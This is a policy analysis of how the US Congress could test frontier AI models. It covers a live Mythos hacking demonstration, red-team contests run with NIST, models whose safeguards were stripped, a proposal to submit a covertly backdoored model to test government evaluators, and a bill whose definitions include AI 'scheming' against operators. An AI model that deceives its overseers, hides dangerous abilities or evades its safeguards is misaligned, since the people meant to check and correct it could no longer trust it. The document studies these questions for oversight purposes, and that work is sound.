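Congressional staff have come closer to a real test with social media. In 2021 the staff of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened an Instagram account as a 13-year-old girl and followed accounts about dieting and eating disorders, according to his office. Blumenthal said that within a day Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted self-harm and eating disorders, according to Axios' *Senators grill Facebook over Instagram's impact on teens* (2021). After CNN sent the company a sample of the recommended accounts, Instagram removed them and admitted that they broke its rules, ABC17 News reported.

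About two months later the staff opened another account and got the same result within an hour. Senator Blumenthal said "Nothing has changed" at a hearing with Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, according to the senator's office. Several other senators revealed there that they had set up fake accounts too, according to Michigan Public (2021).

The staff used the same product as real teenagers, followed steps anyone could repeat, and could judge the results against the company's own rules. They did not report opening a second account that ignored dieting, so the exercise shows what Instagram recommended to a girl already interested in the subject, but not what most 13-year-olds saw.

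The test came long after the product's release, when millions of teenagers were already using it. Staff could test a chatbot the same way, for instance by posing as a child and asking a fixed list of questions every few months. They would learn whether a company was keeping its promises to the public, but not what its next model could do.

### What people learn by typing

At the September event, Pedro Allende, the Department of Homeland Security's under secretary for science and technology, argued for hands-on sessions. He contrasted reading a briefing paper with typing in an attack and seeing the response, which he called "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". His department supports NCITE, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, Bacon's experience suggests that some members had missed a development that specialists had followed for years, and a member who has never heard of abliterated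 models is unlikely to ask whether a bill covers them.

Experts also benefit from exploring models freely. Microsoft's red team often looks into unfamiliar harms that existing sets of test questions do not cover, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team then builds new ways to measure what it finds, which the sessions on Capitol Hill did not do.

Some experimental evidence supports Allende's view. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to use an AI system to help them write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, the writers felt closer to the risk than people who had read an expert's story on the same issue. The difference was a little over a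 third of a standard deviation, so the average writer felt closer to the risk than roughly 64% of the readers did. The effect tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue beforehand.

Support for policy changed less consistently. Compared with reading, writing raised support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The participants were not legislators, and their stories were personalised, unlike a laptop station, so the results apply only loosely to Congress.

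The same experiments also support the main objection to hands-on sessions. The stories were fiction and contained no evidence about how likely a satellite attack was, yet writing them increased support for spending to prevent one. A session about a very unlikely danger might therefore persuade members about as well as a session about a likely one. The organisers choose which danger members experience, and they often want something from Congress. For example, the Center for AI Policy wanted legislation, and Robust Intelligence was selling a filter.

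Lawmakers can also come away from a vivid session with the wrong remedy. After the April event, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that "guardrails need to be attached" to AI models. ChatGPT and Claude already have guardrails, and the models he had just tried were dangerous because someone had removed theirs. A rule requiring developers to add guardrails would not stop people from removing them from open-weight models.

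## The Mythos demonstration to a House committee

On May 13, 2026, members of the House Committee on Homeland Security watched Anthropic staff operate Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that had not been released to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems.

### Anthropic's decision to withhold the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave the model to more than 40 organisations so they could look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined Project Glasswing.

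In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system, and produced a working one on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands.

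Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws before attackers could exploit them. Graham expected the head start to be short because he thought other companies would release similar models within six to 18 months. The company wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Simon Willison, a software developer who quoted the statement on his blog, found the risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams more time.

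Anthropic gave up less by this decision than some coverage suggested. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Anthropic says it was also selling access to Glasswing participants, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. When Congress saw the model, selected customers had already had access to it for five weeks.

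Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. Such safeguards are hard to build because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A filter strict enough to stop attackers may also stop people trying to repair their own systems.

### From staff briefings to a live attack

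The committee's staff heard about the model first, in classified briefings from Anthropic and OpenAI on April 23. An aide told Axios that the briefings covered what the new models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI, which was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in stages, said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week.

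Graham and Josh Tilstra, from Anthropic's national security policy team, led the closed session for members in May, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Garbarino, the committee's chairman, later said that Anthropic told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, and that the model did so and then fixed the vulnerability. The bank was presumably simulated, though Garbarino did not say.

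Lou Correa, a California Democrat, told Politico that the company had shown "how to break into my bank account" (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *New era of cyber threats*). He said the model analysed weaknesses in the code and used one to get in. An aide told Government Executive that members saw how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities" (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*).

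Members then asked about safeguards, the American lead in computing power, how to keep advanced chips out of China, and which federal agencies had the model. In April the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications, was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had no access. Some members asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, was hindering agencies' access.

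Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, could not attend the session. Neither could Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the top Republican and Democrat on its cybersecurity subcommittee. Ramirez's office told CyberScoop that staff would brief her afterwards. Committee Democrats also asked Anthropic for a classified briefing.

### What Garbarino asked for

Garbarino gave his fullest account in a late June interview with Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, and the House Committee on Homeland Security published excerpts. He described Congress as slow and "usually reactive and not proactive", and said it could not wait for such an attack before responding, "because that'll be too late".

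The best-known argument for early action to come out of the demonstration began as a congressman's interpretation of what Anthropic wanted him to conclude. He introduced it with "I think they're showing us that" and then agreed that Congress needed to act soon.

In the published excerpts, Garbarino does not ask for Congress to get access to powerful models before the public does, although some later reports say he did. The closest he came was "I think we should be involved in testing", and he did not specify whether "we" meant his committee, Congress or the government. He also said "we need access to these frontier models" and wanted it "before there's an attack", but he was talking about protecting computer systems, which is mostly a job for agencies and companies. An agency could have access before an attack even if it received the model after its release.

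Just before his remark about testing, he said, "I don't think we should slow down." He also wanted guardrails and supported federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state AI laws. He did not propose giving anyone the power to block a release. His position is consistent if testing happens while the developer is still finishing the product, or if agencies test a model without making the company wait. It would be harder to maintain if a test found a serious problem that took months to fix.

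On the day of the demonstration he made his most specific request, telling Nickel and Miller that he wanted CISA to run Mythos on government networks to check for vulnerabilities. He worried about failing to use the model while China "could only be six to 12 months behind us".

Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) quotes Punchbowl's report that "one unspecified model" had taken 30 seconds to produce a detailed plan to kidnap a lawmaker, and presents this as part of Anthropic's demonstration. At the NCITE session in April, Garbarino had asked a model about kidnapping a member of Congress, so the article probably merged the two events. The difference matters for legislation because anyone could download the kind of model NCITE showed, while Anthropic controlled who used Mythos.

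### Relying on a company's restraint

According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, doubted that every AI company "would have been this responsible in terms of timing of release" with a model like Mythos. He also asked whom the country could rely on before such a model gets out.

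Anthropic decided on its own to hold the model back in April, and it could have chosen to release it. Warner's concern applies more to developers that have not yet faced that choice than to OpenAI, which also restricted its cybersecurity models that spring. If Graham's forecast was right, several developers would face it within 18 months. If one company published the weights of a comparable model, people could get similar capabilities despite the other companies' restrictions.

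Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access to such models. He was speaking on May 12, the day before the demonstration, and singled out the NSA because of its computing expertise. The Trump administration was then arguing over whether the intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate models, and Himes thought Commerce should have a role too.

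Himes was talking about access to "the most capable hacking tools", which serves a different purpose from checking whether a product is safe to release. An agency that spies on foreign networks may want to keep secret some of the flaws it finds. Its results would also often be classified, so most of Congress would never see them.

Warner learned about Mythos from the NSA, whose head, General Joshua Rudd, briefed him and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On June 11 Warner told a Senate hearing that the tool had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. Cumhuriyet's *İddia* reports that an unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could break in that quickly. The official may have had reasons to play the result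 down, but an attacker who has found a flaw may still have to write an exploit and get past other defences.

### What one successful attack can show

The demonstration was good evidence that Mythos could carry out at least one attack from beginning to end under the conditions Anthropic had set up. Anthropic could have rehearsed it, but because it was live, the company could not have edited out mistakes, as it could with the video of a simulated attack that it showed members in 2025.

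No published account explains how closely the target resembled a real bank, whether anyone was defending it, what tools the model had, or how often it had failed at the same task. Members also do not seem to have watched an older model attempt the task, so they could not tell, as at the NCITE sessions, how much of the danger was new.

How much members can learn from a demonstration depends on how the task was chosen. Suppose they thought a model was equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% success rate at such attacks. If the model succeeded at an attack picked at random, they should raise the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 75%. If the company picked an attack it already knew would work, the model would succeed whichever rate was correct, so the probability should stay at 50%.

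Britain's AI Security Institute chose its own tasks for testing Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says it has tracked AI hacking abilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. It found a clear improvement, especially in attacks that require many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute also found the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

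On the same day as the House demonstration, the institute published results for a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, the results include the model's seven failures on the harder task, which an audience that watched only one of the successes would not have known about.

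A committee could learn more from a demonstration without doing any testing itself. It could ask an independent expert to choose the target, request several runs, and have the company give an older model the same task. It could also read what the company has already published. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in a 244-page document called a model card, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

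Even a much better hacking demonstration would not have told members whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports one expert's view that the company's warnings about its own models were "pure hype", and describes Anthropic as presenting itself as the one AI company that people can trust. But the warnings are hard to dismiss entirely, because a British government institute measured the improvement itself.

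Even if the danger is real, demonstrating it could also help Anthropic's business. Garbarino left the demonstration wanting a federal agency to use Mythos, at a time when Anthropic was trying to get its models into more agencies and fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. Anthropic had also been promoting its own regulatory proposals to lawmakers since June and later turned them into a draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices.

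No published account suggests that Anthropic deceived the committee, but even an honest company decides what to show, and Congress depends on it to answer questions afterwards. Later in 2026, after Anthropic disclosed security incidents that occurred during its model evaluations, members of Congress asked for details. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, they called the company's "unwillingness" to provide the information "deeply concerning".

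The letter also cites Anthropic's account that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company did not yet know about it when Graham and Tilstra met the committee in May.

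## Whether Congress could run its own tests

Congress would depend less on company demonstrations if it tested models itself. It already employs some of the people it would need, and one of its support bodies has run a large test of AI models for its own purposes. Getting access to an unreleased model and acting on the results would be harder, because Congress may investigate a product but may not itself decide whether a company can release it.

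### The tools that staff may use

In September 2026, Senate staff could not officially use AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on a user's computer and were the kind of AI that worried many senators most. The Senate's sergeant at arms, whose office oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, had approved three chatbots: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, the office had not approved any agent tools, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The approved chatbots could not open Senate drives, email or shared folders on their own.

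The restriction exists mainly because an agent with access to files could send confidential material elsewhere. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that this risk is significant, although email and online documents carry it too. A spokesperson for the Senate Rules Committee said the Constitution protects the Senate's data and that powerful tools need adequate checks first.

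Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called such arguments a pretext, since large companies with sensitive customer data already use these tools. Schuman's explanation is more convincing. He thinks the sergeant at arms has an incentive to refuse most requests because the office would take the blame if something went wrong. A Senate aide said the chamber was vetting advanced tools for specific uses but gave no date.

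House staff may use Claude as well as the three chatbots approved in the Senate, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. A House policy from September 2024 generally allows AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, and a manager must approve more sophisticated uses, such as drafting a member's talking points. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, says in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* that the differences between House and Senate rules cause confusion and that the chambers' technology offices have offered little training.

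These rules are a smaller obstacle to testing than they seem, because they exist to protect Congress's data, which a test does not need. If the chamber allowed it, staff could run an agent on a separate computer filled with invented documents.

The rules may do more harm by keeping staff unfamiliar with agents. Kovacevich complained that lawmakers are writing rules for technology many of them have never used. A senior Democrat had already answered that argument, telling Axios that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. That is a fair reply on whether to regulate at all, but someone deciding what a test should measure, or how much access a tester needs, would benefit from having watched an agent work.

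### How the Congressional Research Service tested six models

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) employs about 400 analysts and lawyers who answer members' questions in confidence. It also writes bill summaries and has a backlog. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that CRS was looking at developing five models to help, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

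CRS eventually tested six models over two years, on about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that the figure "stunned" the lawmakers present. According to Legis1, a congressional news service, the models produced 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 met the standards.

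This was a pre-deployment test in the sense that CRS had not yet adopted any of the models to write summaries for Congress, although their developers may well have released them already. CRS gave the models a defined task and a large sample of bills. Its own analysts write such summaries, so it had people who could recognise a good one. None of the hands-on sessions on Capitol Hill had all of these features.

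The result led CRS to stop expecting a model to write a whole summary and to divide the work into steps instead, Donfried told the committee. CRS hopes AI can help with some of these steps, such as identifying bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing*.

However, CRS was testing whether the models were useful, and a model that writes poor summaries may still be very good at finding flaws in software. A success rate too low for useful work can also be dangerous. A model that succeeds 3% of the time is useless for summarising bills, but if it could shut down a power station in 3% of its attempts, that would be alarming, because an attacker could keep trying.

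The test was also slow, and the first models were probably out of date by the time Donfried testified. The published figure combines all six models, so it does not show whether the later ones did better. It would also help to know how often an analyst's first draft meets the same standards.

Some members' offices set a lower standard for AI summaries than CRS does. The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, said at the hearing that staff of Representative Keith Self had built their own AI tool to summarise bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. An office can accept a rough summary and check the parts it cares about, but CRS promises every member an authoritative one.

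CRS plans to spend 12 months of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. It has asked for another $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists. The Library of Congress, its parent body, wants $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The specialists would give CRS some experience in evaluating models, but a year is too long for a test that must finish before a release.

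### The office Congress closed and the team that partly replaced it

Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on an inadequately tested "virtual" border fence, built by Boeing from sensors, radars and cameras, that did not work properly. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), by Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the episode. There was evidence of technical problems by 2007, but Congress apparently relied on Boeing's assurances, including testimony that the fence would use "proven technology".

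Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study complicated technologies for its committees, and for more than two decades the office could question claims about technology. It produced about 750 reports, which a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. OTA could also supply technical analysis while members were writing a law. When Congress was debating the Clean Air Act, Kornberg and Kinsella write, OTA's staff used air pollution models to show committees what different provisions would do.

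Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, as part of a Republican effort to shrink the government. At a 2019 hearing, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican who was in Congress in 1995, recalled that many in his party thought the office duplicated other bodies and was no longer neutral. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, argued that nothing had replaced it as a single trusted source of advice. The committee's *Experts Needed* (2020) records the hearing.

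In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team, which has taken over part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. The team grew from 49 people that year to a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 with PhDs, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). It published 32 technology assessments in about six years and can answer a member's question in as little as 24 hours. GAO also has an Innovation Lab of 15 people who build data tools and help with its reports on AI.

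The team is large, but it was not set up to test frontier models, and it also covers subjects such as wind energy and regenerative medicine. GAO's own AI projects, as listed in March 2026, are mostly tools for searching, sorting and summarising text. To test frontier models, GAO would need people who can build realistic tests and get a model to perform at its best, and AI companies pay such people far more than Congress does. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason.

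Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that GAO's team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. In a 2018 paper, he and Zach Graves argued for rebuilding a version of OTA. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

That is about ten times CAISI's annual budget, so the old objection about duplication deserves an answer. OTA spent most of its money on studies of many subjects, and Congress could test a few AI models a year without restoring all of that funding. A small unit inside GAO would cost less. A balanced board like OTA's could choose which models the unit tests, so that a committee chairman could not use it to harass a company or protect one.

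### GAO's undercover tests

GAO also has investigators who test government controls by trying to get around them. Some of their best-known cases involve radioactive material that could be used in a "dirty bomb", which spreads it with ordinary explosives.

In 2016 GAO reported that its investigators had invented three companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. Regulators rejected two of the applications and approved the third. The investigators used the licence to get one seller to agree to supply the material, then altered the licence and got a second seller to agree. The two orders together would have supplied a more dangerous quantity than the licence allowed, but the investigators never took delivery.

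This tested the controls much better than reading the regulators' procedures would have. The investigators also learned where the weakness was. Two of the three applications failed, but sellers had no reliable way to detect an altered licence.

GAO could use the same approach on the government's AI testers. With a developer's help, it could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability and submit it to CAISI under an ordinary-looking name. If CAISI missed the ability, Congress would know that passing CAISI's evaluation was weak evidence that a model was safe. GAO would not need access to any company's unreleased product, and the test would fit GAO's usual job of checking federal agencies.

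Undercover customers could also apply for access to a restricted model such as Mythos to see how carefully the developer screens applicants. That would be a bigger step for GAO, because it would be testing a private company's controls instead of the government's.

### What Congress can demand from agencies and companies

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that either chamber may compel people to give it information it needs for making laws. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court ruled that an inquiry must serve a legislative purpose and that Congress may not expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure. A committee writing a bill on AI testing could easily show such a purpose for demanding a developer's test results.

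Individual members of Congress can only ask a company to cooperate, but a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over material. The House and Senate rules describe that material as documents and various kinds of records, which clearly includes a test report. It is much less certain that a subpoena could make a company give congressional staff three weeks with an unreleased model, or prepare a version without safeguards. The company could also contest the order in court until after the release.

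The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, obtain the federal agency records that GAO needs for its work and sue to get them. CAISI's test results are agency records. The law has exceptions, including one for activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, so GAO might be unable to force the NSA to hand over results it holds.

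GAO's rights to private companies' records are much narrower. It can subpoena those records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them. Companies that sell to the government under certain contracts have to open the records directly related to those contracts, and AI developers sell to the government. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), GAO sought a drug company's records on costs such as research and marketing. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed the public's interest in GAO's investigations against the company's interest in being left alone, and largely denied GAO access. By the same reasoning, a contract to supply chatbots to an agency would probably not entitle GAO to see a developer's research on its next model.

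GAO might get more information from companies by asking for it than by demanding it. An appeals court opinion published by Justia describes an earlier GAO study of the drug industry, in which companies were reluctant to share their costs and prices unless GAO kept them confidential. In 1974 GAO told Senate staff that a voluntary arrangement would yield "far more data" than it could demand by law. The staff would not accept the promise of confidentiality, so GAO gave up on the voluntary study and sent formal demands, and litigation followed.

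An AI test would raise the same difficulty, because the developer would want to protect its trade secrets and Congress would want to use the results in public debate. The two would do best to agree, before the test begins, on what members may publish. Congress could avoid some of the bargaining by giving GAO a legal right of access. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give GAO some new duties concerning AI.

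### Why Congress could not block a release itself

If a congressional test found that a model was dangerous, two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s would prevent Congress from simply ordering the developer not to release it.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The attorney general let him remain in the United States, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule that decision on its own, and the House did so. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto". It held that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the president. A law that let a House committee veto the release of an AI model would fail for the same reason.

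Congress could not give the licensing decision to GAO. A 1985 law on the federal deficit had told the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that this amounted to executing the law. Because Congress can remove the comptroller general, he is its agent and may not hold executive power. GAO could therefore test a model and publish the results, but an executive agency would have to grant or refuse any licence.

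Congress can gain time with a "report and wait" law, which the *Chadha* opinion distinguished from the legislative veto. Under such a law, a new rule goes to Congress and takes effect only after a set period, during which Congress can pass a law to block it. A similar provision might require developers to submit a model and wait 30 days before release, with an executive agency enforcing the delay.

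The delay would rarely be long enough for Congress to pass a law, especially if the president opposed it. But members could use it to hold a hearing, warn the public or press the responsible agency to act. A developer might also prefer to fix a problem quietly before an unfavourable report came out.

### The report that NIST did not publish

If executive agencies must make the decisions anyway, Congress could leave all the testing to them and read their results. The best argument against this is that an administration can withhold the results, as an exercise in October 2024 shows.

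*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exercise worked. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence first helped NIST run an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal endings. Red teamers drawn from the 30 highest scorers then met at a security conference on October 24–26. They split into two teams and attacked systems that four companies had volunteered, looking for failures in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this work.

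The paper calls the organisers' partner at the conference an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", but Wired identified it as NIST in August 2025. According to Wired, the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and showed that parts of NIST's guidance were hard to apply. One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team's report on the vulnerabilities was never published. The participant notes that this was in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

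The timing hints at why NIST withheld the report but does not prove it. The loss was probably modest, since the exercise tested office software and similar products rather than unreleased frontier models. Still, companies that relied on NIST's guide would have benefited from knowing where it fell short, and they learned this only through a journalist.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that if testing is secret, people may suspect favouritism when the testers approve a model, or suspect that the company has displeased the White House when they reject one. Cato accepts that the government should keep secret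 any details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Congress could address part of this problem by getting access to tests that agencies already run. GAO could have requested the NIST report under its right to agency records, and a law could require CAISI to send every evaluation to certain committees. Either would be cheaper than a new testing unit. But GAO cannot request a report it doesn't know exists, and access doesn't help if the test was never run, which could happen if an administration wanted to avoid an embarrassing result and told CAISI to examine something else.

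Congress might also suppress test results. A committee's leaders could withhold a report that embarrassed their party or a large employer in their state. The Office of Technology Assessment reduced this risk by making a summary of each report available to every member, while the full version went to the committee that had asked for it.

### An illustration of a workable test

In a hypothetical example, a committee is drafting a bill to protect water systems from AI-assisted attacks, and a developer plans to release a new model in eight weeks. The committee's chairman and top minority member ask GAO to test the model. The developer agrees to take part after the committee signs an agreement on what it may publish.

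| Part of the test | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Testers | Eight GAO staff and four outside specialists in water systems, none with a financial interest in an AI company |
| Access | The version the developer intends to release, a helpful-only version and the company's previous model, together with its own test records |
| Time | Four weeks for testing and one for writing the report |
| Questions | Can the model take control of a simulated water plant? How much better is it than the previous model? Do its safeguards prevent an attack? |
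| Security | The testers work at the developer's offices, on computers with no connection to the internet or to Congress, and take no copy of the model away |
| Report | A classified version for the committee, and an unclassified summary for every member two weeks before the planned release |

GAO might struggle to find enough specialists. The U.S. Code allows it to host up to 30 employees of private organisations, but they may not see trade secrets or other nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. An engineer on loan from a rival developer could therefore help design the simulated plant but could not have access to the model.

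The testers write down what counts as a successful attack before they begin. They give each version of the model 200 attempts at comparable tasks, and the water specialists judge the results without knowing which version produced them. If all 200 attempts fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate on such tasks is below about 1.5%. They would still have little evidence about other kinds of attack, or about a more skilled user with better tools.

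Suppose the helpful-only version succeeds 30 times, the previous model twice and the release version six times. The new model is clearly more capable than the old one, and its safeguards stop most attacks but not all. The committee also learns that an open-weight release would be much riskier, since users could remove those safeguards.

GAO tells the developer and CISA about the successful attacks immediately, so they can start repairs before the report is finished. The developer may check the unclassified summary for trade secrets but may not change the findings. If the developer decides to release the model anyway, the committee can call its executives to a public hearing and ask the Commerce Department to consider an export control like the one on Fable 5.

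## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Congress could avoid many of these difficulties by ordering an executive agency to do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal proposed this on September 29, 2025, in S. 2938. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make the developers of the largest AI models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that refused could not release their models, but those that took part could do so regardless of the results.

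### What developers would have to do

The Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. Developers would have to give the secretary of energy any materials the programme needed, which could include a model's code, weights, training data and design details. With the weights and code, government testers could examine a model's internal workings and train it further, which few outside evaluators can do.

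The bill would fine a developer that broke these rules at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A month's fine could match the cost of training some models. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. For the largest companies, the minimum fine might still cost less than a long delay.

The ban on deployment covers open-weight releases and any other access "outside the custody of the developer". It would probably have applied when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected customers, although a company could argue that a model on its own servers never leaves its custody. The ban does not cover internal deployment. However, the duty to take part begins when a company takes steps to start training a covered model, so the department could ask for materials long before release.

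People who "substantially" modify a large model would also have to take part. This could include someone who removes the refusals from a large open-weight model and puts the result online, but the department would struggle to fine people who are anonymous or abroad.

The bill also has a drafting problem. Its duties would begin as soon as it became law, up to 90 days before the programme existed. Read literally, it would stop developers from releasing any covered model during that time, because they could not take part in a programme that had not started. A short grace period would fix this.

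### What the department would test for

The tests would be classified. The department would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and jailbreaks at least as effective as those it expected in real life. Where feasible, independent assessors would also examine the models, and some evaluations would be "blind". The bill does not define "blind", but presumably the testers would not know which company had made a model, which would make it harder for them to favour or punish a company.

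The department would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes:

- loss of control over an AI system
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets
- "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system
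- attempts at any of these

Testers could measure some of these risks before release, for instance by having a model attack a simulated power network, but they could not measure the effect on labour markets this way, because it depends on how many employers adopt the model and what they use it for.

The definition of loss of control is too broad to be useful. One of its seven alternatives is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200. Unless the department concentrated on serious cases, it would find that nearly every model was almost certain to cause an incident.

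### A test without a pass mark

The bill requires developers to submit product information to the department before deployment, as described in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) is misleading, because the bill does not require the government to approve a model.

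After testing a model, the department would give its developer a formal report on the risks. It would also recommend ways to reduce them, but could not order the developer to follow the advice. Even if the department found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer could release it immediately without breaking this law.

The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not specify when a developer has finished taking part. On a lenient reading, a developer complies once it has joined the programme and answered every request, even if the tests are still running. A stricter secretary could make the developer wait for the results or keep asking for more materials. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and no procedure for appeals, so an administration could hold a model back for months without having to show that it was dangerous. A fixed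 testing period would remove most of this uncertainty.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) makes a related criticism. It acknowledges that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The description is fair, since a developer that must hand over its weights or pay $1 million a day would feel regulated. But active regulation is not certain to follow, because Congress would have to pass another law to turn the tests into a licensing system, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

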